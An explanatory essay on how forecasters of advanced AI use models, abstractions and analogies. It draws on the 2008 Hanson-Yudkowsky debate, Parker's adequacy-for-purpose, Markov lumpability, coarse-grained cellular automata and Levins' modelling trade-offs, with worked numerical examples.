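# Simplified models and analogies in forecasting advanced AI

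## Models, abstractions and analogies in forecasts about AI

Forecasters of advanced artificial intelligence try to predict when AI systems will match human experts at some kind of work, how fast the systems will improve after that, and how they will behave once people rely on them. Forecasters cannot observe these systems, which do not exist yet, so they rely on simplified descriptions of how AI develops or behaves, or on comparisons with past events such as the Industrial Revolution or the evolution of the human brain. Both methods leave out most of the detail of the real world. For example, a growth curve for computing power leaves out companies, laws and wars, and a comparison with the Industrial Revolution leaves out software.

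Leaving details out of a model sometimes has no effect on the forecast and sometimes changes it completely. Two forecasters can accept the same facts about today's AI and still predict very different futures because they have simplified in different ways.

### The basic terms

A *model* is a simplified description of a system, in words or equations, used to make predictions about it. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is a model of progress in computer hardware.

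An *abstraction* is a description that keeps some details of a thing and drops others. The online essay *A Thorough Introduction to Abstraction* gives the example of a gas, whose pressure can be predicted very precisely from a few summary figures, such as the number of particles and their average energy, without tracking each particle. Such a description leaves things out but may contain nothing false. An *idealization* is a deliberate assumption that the modeller knows to be false, such as the assumption that the molecules of an "ideal gas" take up no room. A familiar idealization in writing about AI is the perfectly rational agent, which always picks whatever best serves its goals.

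An *analogy* is an inference that one thing will have a feature because another thing, similar in some respects, has it. Someone who argues that a computer program will become intelligent because its parts form a network, as brain cells do, is drawing an analogy. The brain is the *source case*, the known thing the argument starts from, and the program is the *target case*, the thing the conclusion is about. The two need not look alike. The MIT Press Reader's *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence* locates the likeness in the relations between things, so a proverb about dogs can fit a situation involving companies.

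A *reference class* is a set of similar past cases used to predict a new one. Taking the *outside view* means predicting from a reference class, as when a publisher estimates a textbook's delivery date from the delivery dates of earlier textbooks. Taking the *inside view* means predicting from the details of the case itself, as when an author lists the chapters, guesses how many weeks each will need and adds them up.

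### The dispute of 2008

In November 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about which of these tools suits the question of machine intelligence. They disagreed about whether a single AI might improve itself, suddenly and without warning, until it had overwhelming power, which Hanson thought much less likely than Yudkowsky did. They soon found that they also disagreed about how to think about the question. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their posts and comments. "Foom" is slang for this sudden self-improvement.

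In June, Yudkowsky (2008) had explained his distrust of comparisons in *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue in which Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep. When his opponent objects that death and sleep are different, Plato accuses him of special pleading, since researchers have found that the outside view predicts better, and every manager of a late software project also insists that his project is different. The opponent replies that life could just as well be compared with a candle, which burns down and does not light again the next day. Yudkowsky thinks the outside view may work poorly when there are several rival reference classes, because two people who each find a different class self-evident have no way to settle the disagreement. This problem hardly arises with textbooks or Christmas shopping, where much the same causes are at work each time.

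Yudkowsky applied this to AI in a follow-up, *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008). A computer chip adds because its maker understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because its beads of solder resemble the beads of an abacus. In the same way, he wrote, nobody should expect a neural network (a program built from many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells) to think merely because it resembles a brain, since earthworms have neurons too.

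This example is less convincing now, as a later commenter under the post pointed out. The AI systems that now write software and prove theorems are neural networks. The argument Yudkowsky attacked is still a bad one, because resemblance to a brain alone gave nobody a way to tell which networks would work. But he had shown only that the argument was bad, which left open whether its conclusion was true.

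On 18 November Yudkowsky explained when he would trust each forecasting method. Where engineers can predict each part precisely, he trusted detailed calculation, such as plotting the course of the first moon rocket before launch. For tasks that closely resemble many earlier ones, and about which people are usually too optimistic, he preferred the record of the earlier ones. For something really new he recommended what he called the weak inside view, which means considering the causes at work and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions only where the support strongly favours one side. He was willing to say, for instance, that technology should advance faster if engineers thought a million times faster, but not how much faster.

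### Hanson's hammer

Hanson disliked the choice between "surface analogies" and "inside views". In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, which he posted on 19 November, he argued that any way of reasoning about a thing neglects some of its details, so that the real choice is between abstractions. He took the hammer as his example and went through the questions someone might ask about it. A selection:

| Question about the hammer | Details to keep |
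|---|---|
| How much energy does a blow deliver? | Length, mass of the head, share of energy lost to recoil |
| Can someone hold it comfortably? | Radius of the handle, friction of its surface, shock absorption |
| How often will a blow miss? | Length, diameter of the head |
| What does it cost to carry in a tool kit? | Volume, mass |
| Would it look good on a wall? | Texture, colour balance |
| Is it safe to hold up in a lightning storm? | Length, electrical conductivity |
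| When will powered hammers replace it? | Cost, human effort and weight of the two tools |

Simple arithmetic answers the first question. Suppose the head has a mass of 0.5 kg, the handle is 0.3 m long, and a carpenter swings the hammer at 20 radians per second. The head moves at 0.3 × 20 = 6 metres per second and has ½ × 0.5 × 6² = 9 joules of kinetic energy. If a tenth of that goes into recoil, 8.1 joules reach the nail. The calculation ignores the hammer's colour, price and owner, but it uses the speed of the swing, which depends on the carpenter. Hanson's three details are therefore enough to compare hammers that the same arm swings equally fast, but they would give a badly wrong answer for a sledgehammer swung by a child.

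What counts as similar to a hammer also depends on the question. Hanson imagined a mask with a similar texture and colour balance. Using that similarity to estimate how hard the mask would be to carry around would be a surface analogy, but for someone choosing wall art, the same similarity is deep. Whether a feature is deep or superficial depends on the purpose of the comparison, so when Yudkowsky complains that a comparison rests on surface features, he also needs to say what the comparison is for.

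Hanson concluded from this that people who cannot find a relevant abstraction fall back on commonly interesting features, and guess that things sharing those features will share others. He called this analogizing, and said it fails when the abstraction behind it offers too little insight for the purpose at hand. But he denied that every comparison of different things is an analogy in this sense. A physicist who uses one equation for a hammer and a golf club, for example, has a reason to think that the equation covers both.

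Hanson had complained in June, in a comment under *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, that Yudkowsky saw only surface similarities in his comparisons because he did not appreciate the abstractions behind them. The complaint has some merit. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review, argues that although lawyers begin by perceiving a similarity between two cases, their knowledge and training shape what they perceive. An expert may well see a real similarity where a layman sees a coincidence. But an astrologer can also reply that his critics have not learned to see the pattern, so this defence carries weight only if there are other reasons to trust the expert's abstraction. Hanson thought there were such reasons in his case. He relied on academic studies of innovation and economic growth, and claimed that in their terms the arrival of humans, of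 farming and of industry were relevantly similar to the future arrival of machine minds.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2008) replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, describing an abstraction as a boundary around possible things and an instruction to lump them together for the purpose of prediction. Drawing the boundary is therefore much of the work of predicting. Hanson had used the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI, and Yudkowsky wrote that doing so was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there." If the four belong together, self-improving AI will probably resemble the other three, but whether they belong together was the point in dispute.

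So he asked where boundaries come from, and distinguished those that people draw by noticing similarities from those they draw by reasoning about causes. His example was Socrates drinking hemlock. One can predict that Socrates will die because he is human, and the humans observed so far have died when they drank hemlock. Or one can predict from his biochemistry and the behavior of organic molecules that coniine, the poison in hemlock, will disrupt the junctions between his nerves and muscles. One can make the second prediction even if nobody has ever seen a person drink hemlock.

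Both arguments reach the same conclusion about Socrates, but they can lead to different predictions when the circumstances change. Coniine kills by paralysing the muscles used for breathing, so a patient who is put on a ventilator in time may survive until the poison wears off. Someone who knows this mechanism can see which step the ventilator interrupts, but someone who knows only that humans die of hemlock has no reason to expect the patient to survive.

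One reader complained in the comments that the contest was unfair because Yudkowsky had set a five-year-old's reasoning against a college graduate's. Another asked how much he thought he knew about the underlying mechanics of what he was analysing. The second question seems more damaging. Reasoning from causes is better when one has the causes right. Athenians executed people with hemlock quite reliably without knowing anything about nerve junctions, and a confident but mistaken theory of the poison would have served them worse than the record of its effects did. Modern chemists understand how hemlock works, but there was no comparable body of knowledge about self-improving AI in 2008.

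Yudkowsky then returned to the tool kit. Hanson had said that the difficulty of carrying a hammer depends on its volume and mass, and Yudkowsky objected that shape matters too. He gave the example of a thin pin ten feet long. If the pin is steel and two millimetres thick, it has a volume of about 10 cubic centimetres and a mass of about 75 grams, while the half-kilogram hammer head alone has a volume of about 64 cubic centimetres. Judged by volume and mass, the pin is much easier to carry, but it will not fit in the box. Anyone who hears the objection accepts it at once, without looking up records of people who carried pins, because they can picture packing the pin and see that its shape matters. Yudkowsky concluded that people use this kind of causal picture to choose and repair their abstractions even when they do not mention it.

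Hanson's rule works well enough for the pliers, chisels and screwdrivers that people normally put in a tool kit, which are all compact. It fails for an object that isn't compact, because the rule leaves out size.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the hammer example supported Hanson's case. Nobody in the examples learns anything new about the hammer by grouping it with other things. They learn by inspecting it, such as by weighing it, measuring it or checking whether it conducts. Nobody could inspect a self-improving AI, and Hanson proposed to learn about it from a group that included farming. The objection is fair, because the hammer example shows that relevance depends on the question, but not that large historical transitions resemble one another in the relevant way.

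Hanson replied in the comments that everything is new to us at some point, and that people can only make sense of new things with the abstractions they have collected from old ones. He said his own abstractions were not an arbitrary list of events, because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades on systems whose overall capability grows with their knowledge. He argued that a self-improving AI, as Yudkowsky described it, would be such a system.

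### Common ground, and what it leaves open

The two were closer on method than the tone of the exchange suggests. In a post of 18 November, Hanson wrote that he thought they agreed that mathematics and deep insights can be powerful relative to trend fitting and crude analogies, and that long-term historical trends are some guide to the future, but not a strong one. Neither thought that a forecaster could do without abstractions, or that a feature shared by two cases proves anything by itself.

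Even the contrast between similarity and causes is not entirely sharp. Yudkowsky granted that a causal model also relies on similarity, but at the level of parts. Life was unlike anything before it, he wrote, but it consisted of atoms that behaved like all other atoms, in a new arrangement. The Plato of his dialogue similarly says that engineers assume each screw will behave as screws always have. Both the outside and inside views therefore rest on assumptions that need justifying. Someone taking the outside view assumes that the whole case resembles earlier cases, while someone taking the inside view assumes that the parts resemble earlier parts and that they have understood how the parts fit together.

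They disagreed about what justifies trusting an abstraction. Hanson wanted it to have a record of use. In a post of 3 December, *Test Near, Apply Far*, he argued that new theories and abstractions are far too easy to invent, and that people should test them on nearby matters, where they know a lot, before applying them to distant ones. He still holds this view in the later post *Vet Abstractions*, where he calls the failure to test abstractions his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He suggests finding examples and seeing which of the abstract claims hold for them, or comparing the inferences from two related abstractions, but adds that there is no general recipe.

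Yudkowsky replied to the December post by testing Hanson's rule on a historical case. He asked which abstraction, already tested before human intelligence existed, would have let an observer predict what human intelligence would do. Hanson said it was hard to know what evidence such an observer would have had, and admitted that some possible observers might not have had enough to do a decent job. So a forecaster can follow the rule faithfully and still miss the largest events. An untested abstraction would not necessarily have done better, though, and the observer might have had to stay very uncertain.

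Neither Hanson's nor Yudkowsky's preferred abstraction meets both men's standards when applied to machine intelligence. Growth economists had spent decades testing the abstractions Hanson preferred, but human brains, all running at much the same speed, did the thinking in every economy they studied. Yudkowsky's account of the mechanism covered a change in what does the thinking and how fast, but, as Hanson complained, it had no history of successful use on other cases. To choose between them, a forecaster would have to know whether the details each leaves out could change the answer to the particular question, and the 2008 exchange ended without a method for finding out.

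## Choosing which details to leave out

As in Hanson's hammer example, the details worth keeping depend on the question, so a forecaster has to settle the question first. "Will AI get better at mathematics?" is little help, because nearly any detail might bear on it. "What share of the problems in this test will the best AI system solve next December?" is more useful because it specifies a quantity and a date, so a forecaster can check whether each detail could change that quantity by then.

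In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues that a model must suit five things jointly: a goal, a target (the part of the world the model describes), a user, a method of use and the circumstances of use. Describing the target accurately is therefore not enough. Very accurate equations explain nothing to a user who cannot follow them, and a simplification that is harmless with one method of measuring the starting conditions may magnify the errors of another method. Parker gives the example of a Rhine delta model that researchers built to compare water policies up to the end of this century. They had five years and many policies to try, so the model had to run quickly as well as give good enough answers.

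Parker also distinguishes between a model's adequacy in a single instance and its adequacy for a type of use. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it then achieves the goal, and adequate for a type of use if uses of that type are *very likely* to achieve the goal. How likely they need to be can depend on the stakes. Her example is a model that predicts whether the sea will rise above dangerous levels during a hurricane. The type of use covers trained forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, following their usual method over a 48-hour forecast period, with no power cuts and a climate like today's.

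The distinction matters a great deal for forecasts of one-off events. Suppose twenty people each name a different year from 2027 to 2046 for the automation of AI research. If it happens in that period, one of them will be right, even if the years were assigned at random. Random assignment would then have been adequate for that person's forecast, but it isn't reliable enough to use again.

### Two questions about AI

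Parker's five items might look like this for forecasts of next year's best score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) and of the year AI systems take over AI research.

| | Next year's best score | Year AI takes over AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The score, to within 5 percentage points | The year, to within 5 years |
| Target | The leading AI systems and one fixed set of problems | Everything that goes into AI research, from ideas to chips |
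| User | A firm choosing which software to buy | A government deciding when new laws must be ready |
| Method | Extend the line through past scores | List the tasks and estimate when AI will do each |
| Circumstances | Same test, same rules, no halt in development | Laws, budgets and technology that may all change |

The goal in the right-hand column is still ambiguous. "Take over" could mean that AI systems are able to do every research task, that they do most of the work, or that laboratories have stopped employing human researchers. These events might be years apart. A forecast of the last one has to account for how companies hire and fire, which a forecast of the first can leave out.

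A benchmark score is already an abstraction, even though it looks definite. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, quote the biologist Robert Rosen, who thought no act of abstraction could be greater than collapsing a phenomenon into a single number. In their example, the depth of water in a rain gauge depends on the wind as well as the rain. A benchmark score likewise depends on both the AI system and the test conditions, such as how many attempts the system gets at each problem. A forecaster can leave out the number of attempts only if next year's testers allow the same number.

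Forecasters can also learn more from experience with benchmark forecasts. These come due every year for many benchmarks, so a forecaster can count how often a method succeeds. But AI systems will take over AI research at most once. Parker's concept of reliability in a type of use still applies to a model of that event, because Parker defines it by what would happen if people used the model in that way, even if they never do. The evidence for it has to be indirect, though, such as how the model is built and how well its parts perform.

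### Four grounds for omission

A forecaster can reasonably leave out a detail if it will stay constant over the forecast period, if its effect is smaller than the allowed error, if the variables still in the model already capture its effect, or if the errors from leaving it out cancel out.

Forecasters probably leave out a detail most often because it has stayed constant, though they usually don't say so. If something stayed the same while past scores rose, a line drawn through those scores already includes its effect. The same is true of a constant rate of change. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, published a graph in which the ratings of computer chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for over thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. Someone could have extended that line without thinking about computing power. But suppose that each doubling of computing power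 adds 50 points to the rating and takes two years, so that programs gain 25 points a year. If doublings start to take four years, the gain falls to 12.5 points a year and the extended line predicts ratings that are too high, even though each doubling still adds 50 points.

Whether an effect is small enough to ignore depends on the error allowed. Suppose the answer key is wrong for four of a benchmark's 200 problems. These errors can shift a score by at most 2 percentage points, so a forecaster who only needs to be within 5 points can ignore them. They matter most for the question "Will any system score above 98%?", because a system that answered all 200 problems correctly would score exactly 98%. Small effects can also compound over time. If a model overstates a quantity's yearly growth factor by 10%, its forecast is 10% too high after one year, but about 2.6 times the true value (1.1¹⁰)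 after ten.

The case in which other variables carry the effect needs a more exact statement. A law restricting chip exports can drop out of a forecast if it affects AI only through the number of chips that developers own, and the model includes that number. If the law also leads researchers to move abroad, the number of chips no longer carries its whole effect. Statisticians call a summary that carries everything relevant a *sufficient statistic*. Write H for the full history, S for the summary and F for the future quantity. The summary is sufficient for predicting F when

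P(F | S, H) = P(F | S).

Someone who knows the summary S would not change any probability for F after learning the rest of the history H. *Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata* writes this condition as I[F; S] = I[F; H], where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose somebody tosses a bent coin ten times and gets seven heads. To predict the next toss, a forecaster can keep the totals and ignore the order if the tosses are independent and the coin keeps its shape. If the coin bends a little further with every toss, the order matters, because the later tosses are better evidence than the early ones. So whether a summary is sufficient depends on how the system works, which can't be determined from the summary alone.

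The goal is to find the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full history does. We can find it by grouping histories together exactly when they give the same probabilities for the future. *Computational Mechanics* calls these groups causal states. They are sufficient for predicting futures of all lengths, whereas other summaries can be sufficient for next year but fail for the years after.

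Cancellation is the weakest of the four grounds for leaving out a detail. Parker points out that a model may predict well because all its errors are small, or because larger errors mostly offset one another. A forecast of when research will be automated might ignore both a chip shortage that delays automation by three years and AI assistance that brings it forward by three years, and still get the year right. But to know that the two effects cancel, the forecaster needs a fair idea of the size of each, and might as well include both.

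Errors cancel more reliably when there are many of them and they are independent. If forecasts for 100 benchmarks each have a typical error of 10 points, and the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the forecast of the average score has a typical error of 10/√100 = 1 point. The errors will not cancel like this if they share a cause, such as a slump in investment that lowers all 100 scores.

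### When separate cases can share one description

Forecasters often merge cases, for example by treating all AI companies as "the industry". For *Markov chains*, a large class of systems, mathematicians have an exact test of when merging does no harm. A Markov chain moves from state to state, and the probabilities for its next state depend only on its present one. *What Is a Macrostate?* explains that the sequence of causal states just described is a Markov process, because each state contains all the relevant information about its past.

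Suppose that someone sorts the states of a Markov chain into groups and records only which group the system is in. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved when the groups themselves form a Markov chain, a property known as *lumpability*. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, restate the theorem. For any two groups, every state in the first must have the same total probability of moving into the second. In symbols, for all groups A and B, and all states x and x′ in A,

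Σ P(x → y) = Σ P(x′ → y), summing over all states y in B.

If every state in A has the same total probability of moving to B, that total is the probability of moving from A to B in the merged chain. The states in A can differ in other ways, such as which members of B they lead to.

To apply the test, suppose that each of 100 firms either uses AI agents or does not, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰. At each step, a randomly picked firm copies what another randomly picked firm does. If 30 firms use agents, the number of users rises when a non-user copies a user, which has a probability of 70/100 × 30/99, or about 21%. This probability is the same whichever 30 firms use agents, so a forecaster can track only the number of users, which reduces 10³⁰ states to 101. Atay and colleagues prove that this kind of symmetry is enough for lumpability.

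Now suppose that every firm copies one market leader instead. When there are 30 users, the number has a 70% chance of rising if the leader is one of them and no chance if it isn't. The test fails because the probability no longer depends only on the number of users. The forecaster can repair the model by also recording whether the leader uses agents, and can still leave out which other firms do.

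### A merged forecast that goes wrong

This kind of failure is easy to miss when the merged cases are possible worlds. Suppose a forecaster thinks we are equally likely to live in a fast world, where some AI milestone has a 20% chance of arriving each year until it does, or a slow world, where the yearly chance is 2%. The forecaster would make this mistake by putting only the average, ½ × 20% + ½ × 2% = 11%, in the model.

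There are three states: fast world without the milestone, slow world without the milestone, and milestone reached. The forecaster has merged the first two, which violates Kemeny and Snell's condition because that requires both to have the same chance of moving to "milestone reached". The chance is 20% in the fast world and 2% in the slow world.

With the merged model, the chance that the milestone arrives within n years is 1 − 0.89ⁿ. The correct figure is 1 − ½(0.8ⁿ + 0.98ⁿ).

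| Years | Merged model | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 21% | 20% |
| 5 | 44% | 38% |
| 10 | 69% | 54% |
| 20 | 90% | 66% |

The merged model is exact for the first year but then becomes less accurate, because each year without the milestone makes it more likely that the world is slow. After ten such years, the chance of being in the fast world has fallen from 50% to about 12%. The chance of the milestone arriving in the eleventh year is then about 4%, but the merged model still gives 11%.

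Atay and colleagues describe such memory effects as a common result of merging states that do not satisfy the condition. The merged system's past helps predict its future because it contains information about a dropped variable. These effects need not appear from every starting point. For example, a forecaster who was certain of being in the fast world could safely use a constant 20%.

This error is also easy to fix. A forecaster can count the years that have passed and lower the yearly chance accordingly, without finding out which world is the real one. The simple model's error is just under 4 percentage points at four years and nearly 6 at five, so a forecaster who needs to be within 5 points could keep that model for forecasts of up to four years.

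The error in this example arises because a fast world stays fast and a slow world stays slow. If a new coin toss decided each year whether that year was fast or slow, 11% would be exactly right for any number of years. When the yearly chance is unknown but fixed, using its average always overstates the chance that the event will happen over more than one year. Forecasters can easily make this mistake when they average the yearly probabilities of an optimistic and a pessimistic expert. They can avoid it by averaging the two experts' ten-year probabilities instead.

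### When the causes change

Forecasters can leave out a detail because it stays constant, as the fast and slow worlds do, but this reason fails when something underlying a pattern changes during the forecast period. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) distrusted many extrapolations for this reason. He worried about people taking generalizations that describe only the results of certain causes and applying them to a period when the causes are different.

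Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law. He would not have objected to someone in 2008 extending the law to 2015 because it had been reasonably steady, though he did not think the outcome was certain. But he objected to graphs by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil that extended it well past the point where $1,000 buys a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky assumed that superintelligent machines would be designing the chips by then. Human engineers had produced the trend, and the speed of their thinking presumably affected how long each doubling took.

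Past data cannot settle how much chip designers' thinking speed mattered, because that speed hardly varied. One possible rule is that the number of transistors doubles every two years, whoever designs the chips. Another is that the doubling time is two years divided by the designers' thinking speed, where human speed counts as 1. Both rules fit the historical record equally well. For designers who think a million times faster, the first still gives two years and the second gives about 63 seconds. Neither is very plausible. The second, for example, would require factories and experiments to speed up as much as the designers did. Yudkowsky did not claim to know the right rule, and allowed that computing power might shoot up to the limits of physics and then stop growing. He was sure only of the direction, and wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if superintelligent machines made slower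 progress than human engineers.

The causes were arguably never as constant as this suggests. Engineers were already using computers to design and check new chips, and each generation of computers gave them more help. The doubling time did not shrink, possibly because each generation of chips was also harder to design. This counts against describing the record as the work of unaided human brains, but it doesn't make long extrapolations safer. If the trend stayed steady because growing help offset growing difficulty, a sudden large increase in help could disrupt it.

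Yudkowsky also mentioned house prices, which rose for a long time and then fell without much change in the underlying causes. So a forecaster needs to check the causes, but that alone does not make an extrapolation safe.

He asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his own series of historical growth spurts, from animal brains to industry, did not continue. Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as it had. Hanson was only modestly confident, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. He claimed only that the pattern was more likely than not to survive a change in the causes.

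The warning often matters little when forecasting next year's benchmark score, since the people, methods and machines behind the scores may not change much in a year. It applies fully when forecasting the year in which AI takes over AI research, because that event would itself change what produces the progress. AI systems will also presumably do a growing share of the research before they do all of it, so the causes of progress will start to change before the predicted date. A forecaster who extends the old trend up to that date assumes that partial automation makes no difference to the pace of research.

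### Why coarse models can work at all

Work on cellular automata partly explains why simple models can sometimes predict complicated systems. A cellular automaton of the simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Some produce patterns so intricate that the only known way to find the state after a million steps is to compute every step. Systems for which no shortcut exists are called *computationally irreducible*.

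Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to find a coarser description for each of the 256 rules. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and gave each block a single value, which discards information. A coarser description counted as a success if running the original rule and then simplifying the result always gave the same answer as simplifying first and then running a coarser rule. They succeeded for 240 rules.

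One success was rule 146, which produces a random-looking pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the cells into blocks of three, and gave a block the value 1 if all three cells were 1, and 0 otherwise. The blocks then follow a very simple rule, in which a block is 1 at the next coarse step only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now. This works because under rule 146, three adjacent 1s can arise only from five adjacent 1s, so solid stretches of 1s shrink from both ends at a fixed speed, whatever happens around them.

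The result shows that a detail can be left out for two different reasons. Sometimes it makes no difference to how the system develops. In other cases, including rule 146, it makes a large difference that may spread without limit, but only affects features that the coarse description does not track. The second reason could apply in AI forecasting. Which company first has a certain idea might change the whole later history of the industry but have little effect on the year some system passes a given test.

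A correct coarse description may be nearly useless. Rule 110, a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation a computer can, has a simple coarse version. It groups the cells into blocks of five and gives a block the value 1 only if its cells are 01010, a combination that rule 110 never produces. The coarse forecast that every block will be 0 from the first coarse step onwards is therefore always true, but it gives almost no information about the individual cells.

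Twelve of the 16 failures involve rules whose behaviour looks random, but the other four involve a rule with simple, repetitive behaviour and its mirror images and similar variants. Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether these 16 have no coarse description or whether their computers were too slow to find one. Either way, a system's apparent complexity is a poor guide to whether a simple model of it exists.

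*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) draws a much broader conclusion, that irreducibility is no obstacle to approximate prediction in any natural or social science with empirical foundations. The paper states this as a belief, and the work on cellular automata supports it only weakly. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew the exact rule for each system and could check every case, but nobody knows the rules by which an AI industry develops.

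A model can also be simple because few of its parameters, the fixed numbers that govern its behaviour, matter. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes compressing a system's parameters from compressing its states, as in the cellular automata. When the parameters can be compressed, many combinations of them lead to nearly the same large-scale result.

In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Machta, Chachra and colleagues studied why some details of a system matter little for predicting its behavior. In one of their models, particles hop along a line, and seven parameters give the probabilities that a particle stays put or moves to each of the six nearest sites. They calculated how well an observer could detect small changes in the parameters from where the particles end up. After a single step, changes in all seven are equally easy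 to detect. After several steps, a few combinations of parameters dominate, mainly the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their average drift and how fast they spread out. The other combinations have less and less effect on where the particles end up, so they become harder to detect and a forecaster has less need to know them.

Suppose one particle moves one site left or right at every step, with equal probability. Another stays put three-quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two sites left or right, again with equal probability. After one step, the first particle has certainly moved and the second probably hasn't. But both rules have the same average movement (zero) and the same variance per step (one), and after 100 steps each particle has about a 73% probability of being within ten sites of where it started.

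Machta and colleagues call the influential combinations of parameters "stiff", and report that models from many fields have only a few of them. In some of these models, inferring the least important combination would take around ten billion times as much data as inferring the most important. They add that this simplicity appears only when people observe the system coarsely. Experimenters who measure one parameter at a time should not expect to find it.

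Whether a forecast of AI progress can leave out a detail depends on the question. Suppose that progress on some benchmark depends on effective computing power, which is spending multiplied by computation per dollar and by the efficiency of the algorithms. One forecaster thinks these grow each year by factors of 2, 1.5 and 2, and another thinks the factors are 3, 1.25 and 1.6. Both get a total factor of 6, so they make the same prediction for next year and can leave out how growth is split between the three factors. But if spending stops growing, the first forecaster expects effective computing power to grow by a factor of 3 a year and the second by a factor of 2, so a forecast for that case has to include the split.

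### Generality, realism and precision

In his 1966 article *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the biologist Richard Levins considered what models must give up. He imagined a model that copied nature faithfully, with perhaps a hundred linked equations. It would have more parameters than anyone could measure, nobody could solve the equations, and even a solution would mean nothing to readers. Computers have since made such equations easier to solve, but they have helped less with measuring the parameters and understanding the solutions.

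Levins concluded that biologists cannot maximize generality, realism and precision in one manageable model. Some give up generality to make exact predictions about one population, such as the fish in a particular fishery. Others give up realism and write exact equations that apply to many species but ignore most of what biologists know about them. Levins preferred to give up precision. Such models cover many cases and reflect the known causes, but predict only whether something will rise or fall. He proposed trusting results that several different models produced.

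The same three choices appear in AI forecasts. A line through the scores on one benchmark is precise and may be realistic, but it applies only to that benchmark. An equation for economic growth applies to both farming and software, but it omits nearly all the detail of each. Yudkowsky's claim that faster-thinking engineers would bring faster progress gives up precision, so it is no use to a firm that needs to predict next year's benchmark score to within 5 points.

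The evolutionary biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober disputed the trade-off in their 1993 paper *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. They argued that a modeller can sometimes improve on one of the three aims without sacrificing the others. For example, adding a ceiling to an equation for exponential growth produces a more general equation, which still covers unlimited growth as the special case where the ceiling is infinitely high. The new equation covers more systems and describes them more realistically, and its numbers are just as exact.

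They seem to be right that there is no logical conflict. But Levins started from the limits of what people can measure, and a ceiling is one more number that somebody has to estimate. In the standard equation, a quantity that now stands at 1 grows 0.1% more slowly than it would without a ceiling if the ceiling is 1,000, and 0.01% more slowly if it is 10,000. No realistic data on AI could distinguish these two cases, and with a short record the extra parameter may just fit noise. A forecaster can leave out the ceiling when predicting next year's value, but it is the most important number in the model for predicting where growth will stop. It will then have to be estimated from something other than the growth curve, such as the physical limits of chips or the supply of electricity.

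## Writing out an analogy as an argument and judging its strength

Someone who compares AI with a past event leaves out most of the details of both, usually without listing them. Writing the comparison out as an argument makes it easier to see whether a missing detail matters. The argument starts with some features that the source case (the past event) shares with the target case (AI). The forecaster then predicts that the target case will also have a further feature of the source case. This prediction depends on a *linking principle*, the general claim that cases with the shared features also have the predicted one. People often leave this principle unstated, although the strength of the argument depends mostly on it.

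The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from pharmacology. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was looking for synthetic compounds that relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine, made mice curve their tails into an S, an effect that researchers had seen only with morphine. Its chemical structure also resembled morphine's, so Schaumann guessed that it might relieve pain as well. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did.

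The philosopher Trudy Govier (1989), in *Analogies and Missing Premises*, discusses an analogy that is closer to forecasting. Some campaigners argue that citizens can bring about the abolition of war because citizens brought about the abolition of slavery. The two arguments might look like this when written out:

| | Meperidine | Abolition of war |
|---|---|---|
| Source case | Morphine | Slavery |
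| Shared features | Chemical structure, effect on the tails of mice | Old institution, powerful defenders, organized opposition |
| Predicted feature | Relieves pain | Citizens can bring about its abolition |
| Linking principle | Compounds with this structure and this effect on mice relieve pain | Organized citizens can abolish institutions of this kind |
| Support for the principle | One drug and some chemistry | Slavery, and any similar cases the campaigner can name |

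The last row is the most open to dispute. Schaumann had little support for his principle, because morphine was the only other substance known to have that effect on mice. The analogy justified testing meperidine for pain relief, but it was too weak to replace the tests. A forecaster can't yet test future AI systems, and so needs better support for the principle than Schaumann did.

### Similarities, differences and unknowns

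The philosopher Mary Hesse wrote analogies in two columns, one for the source case and one for the target case. The known similarities make up the *positive analogy* and the known differences the *negative analogy*, terms she took from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the source case that the target case may or may not have. The feature being predicted always starts in the neutral analogy, usually along with many others.

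In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants, because they orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons. Reid knew of several similarities (the positive analogy), but he didn't know whether the planets shared nearly everything that matters to living things, such as air and liquid water (the neutral analogy). John Stuart Mill dismissed the argument because people knew so little about the planets. The later logician Susan Stebbing thought it not implausible, because Reid had concluded so little. These judgments don't really conflict, since Reid's similarities may justify taking the idea seriously without justifying any particular probability.

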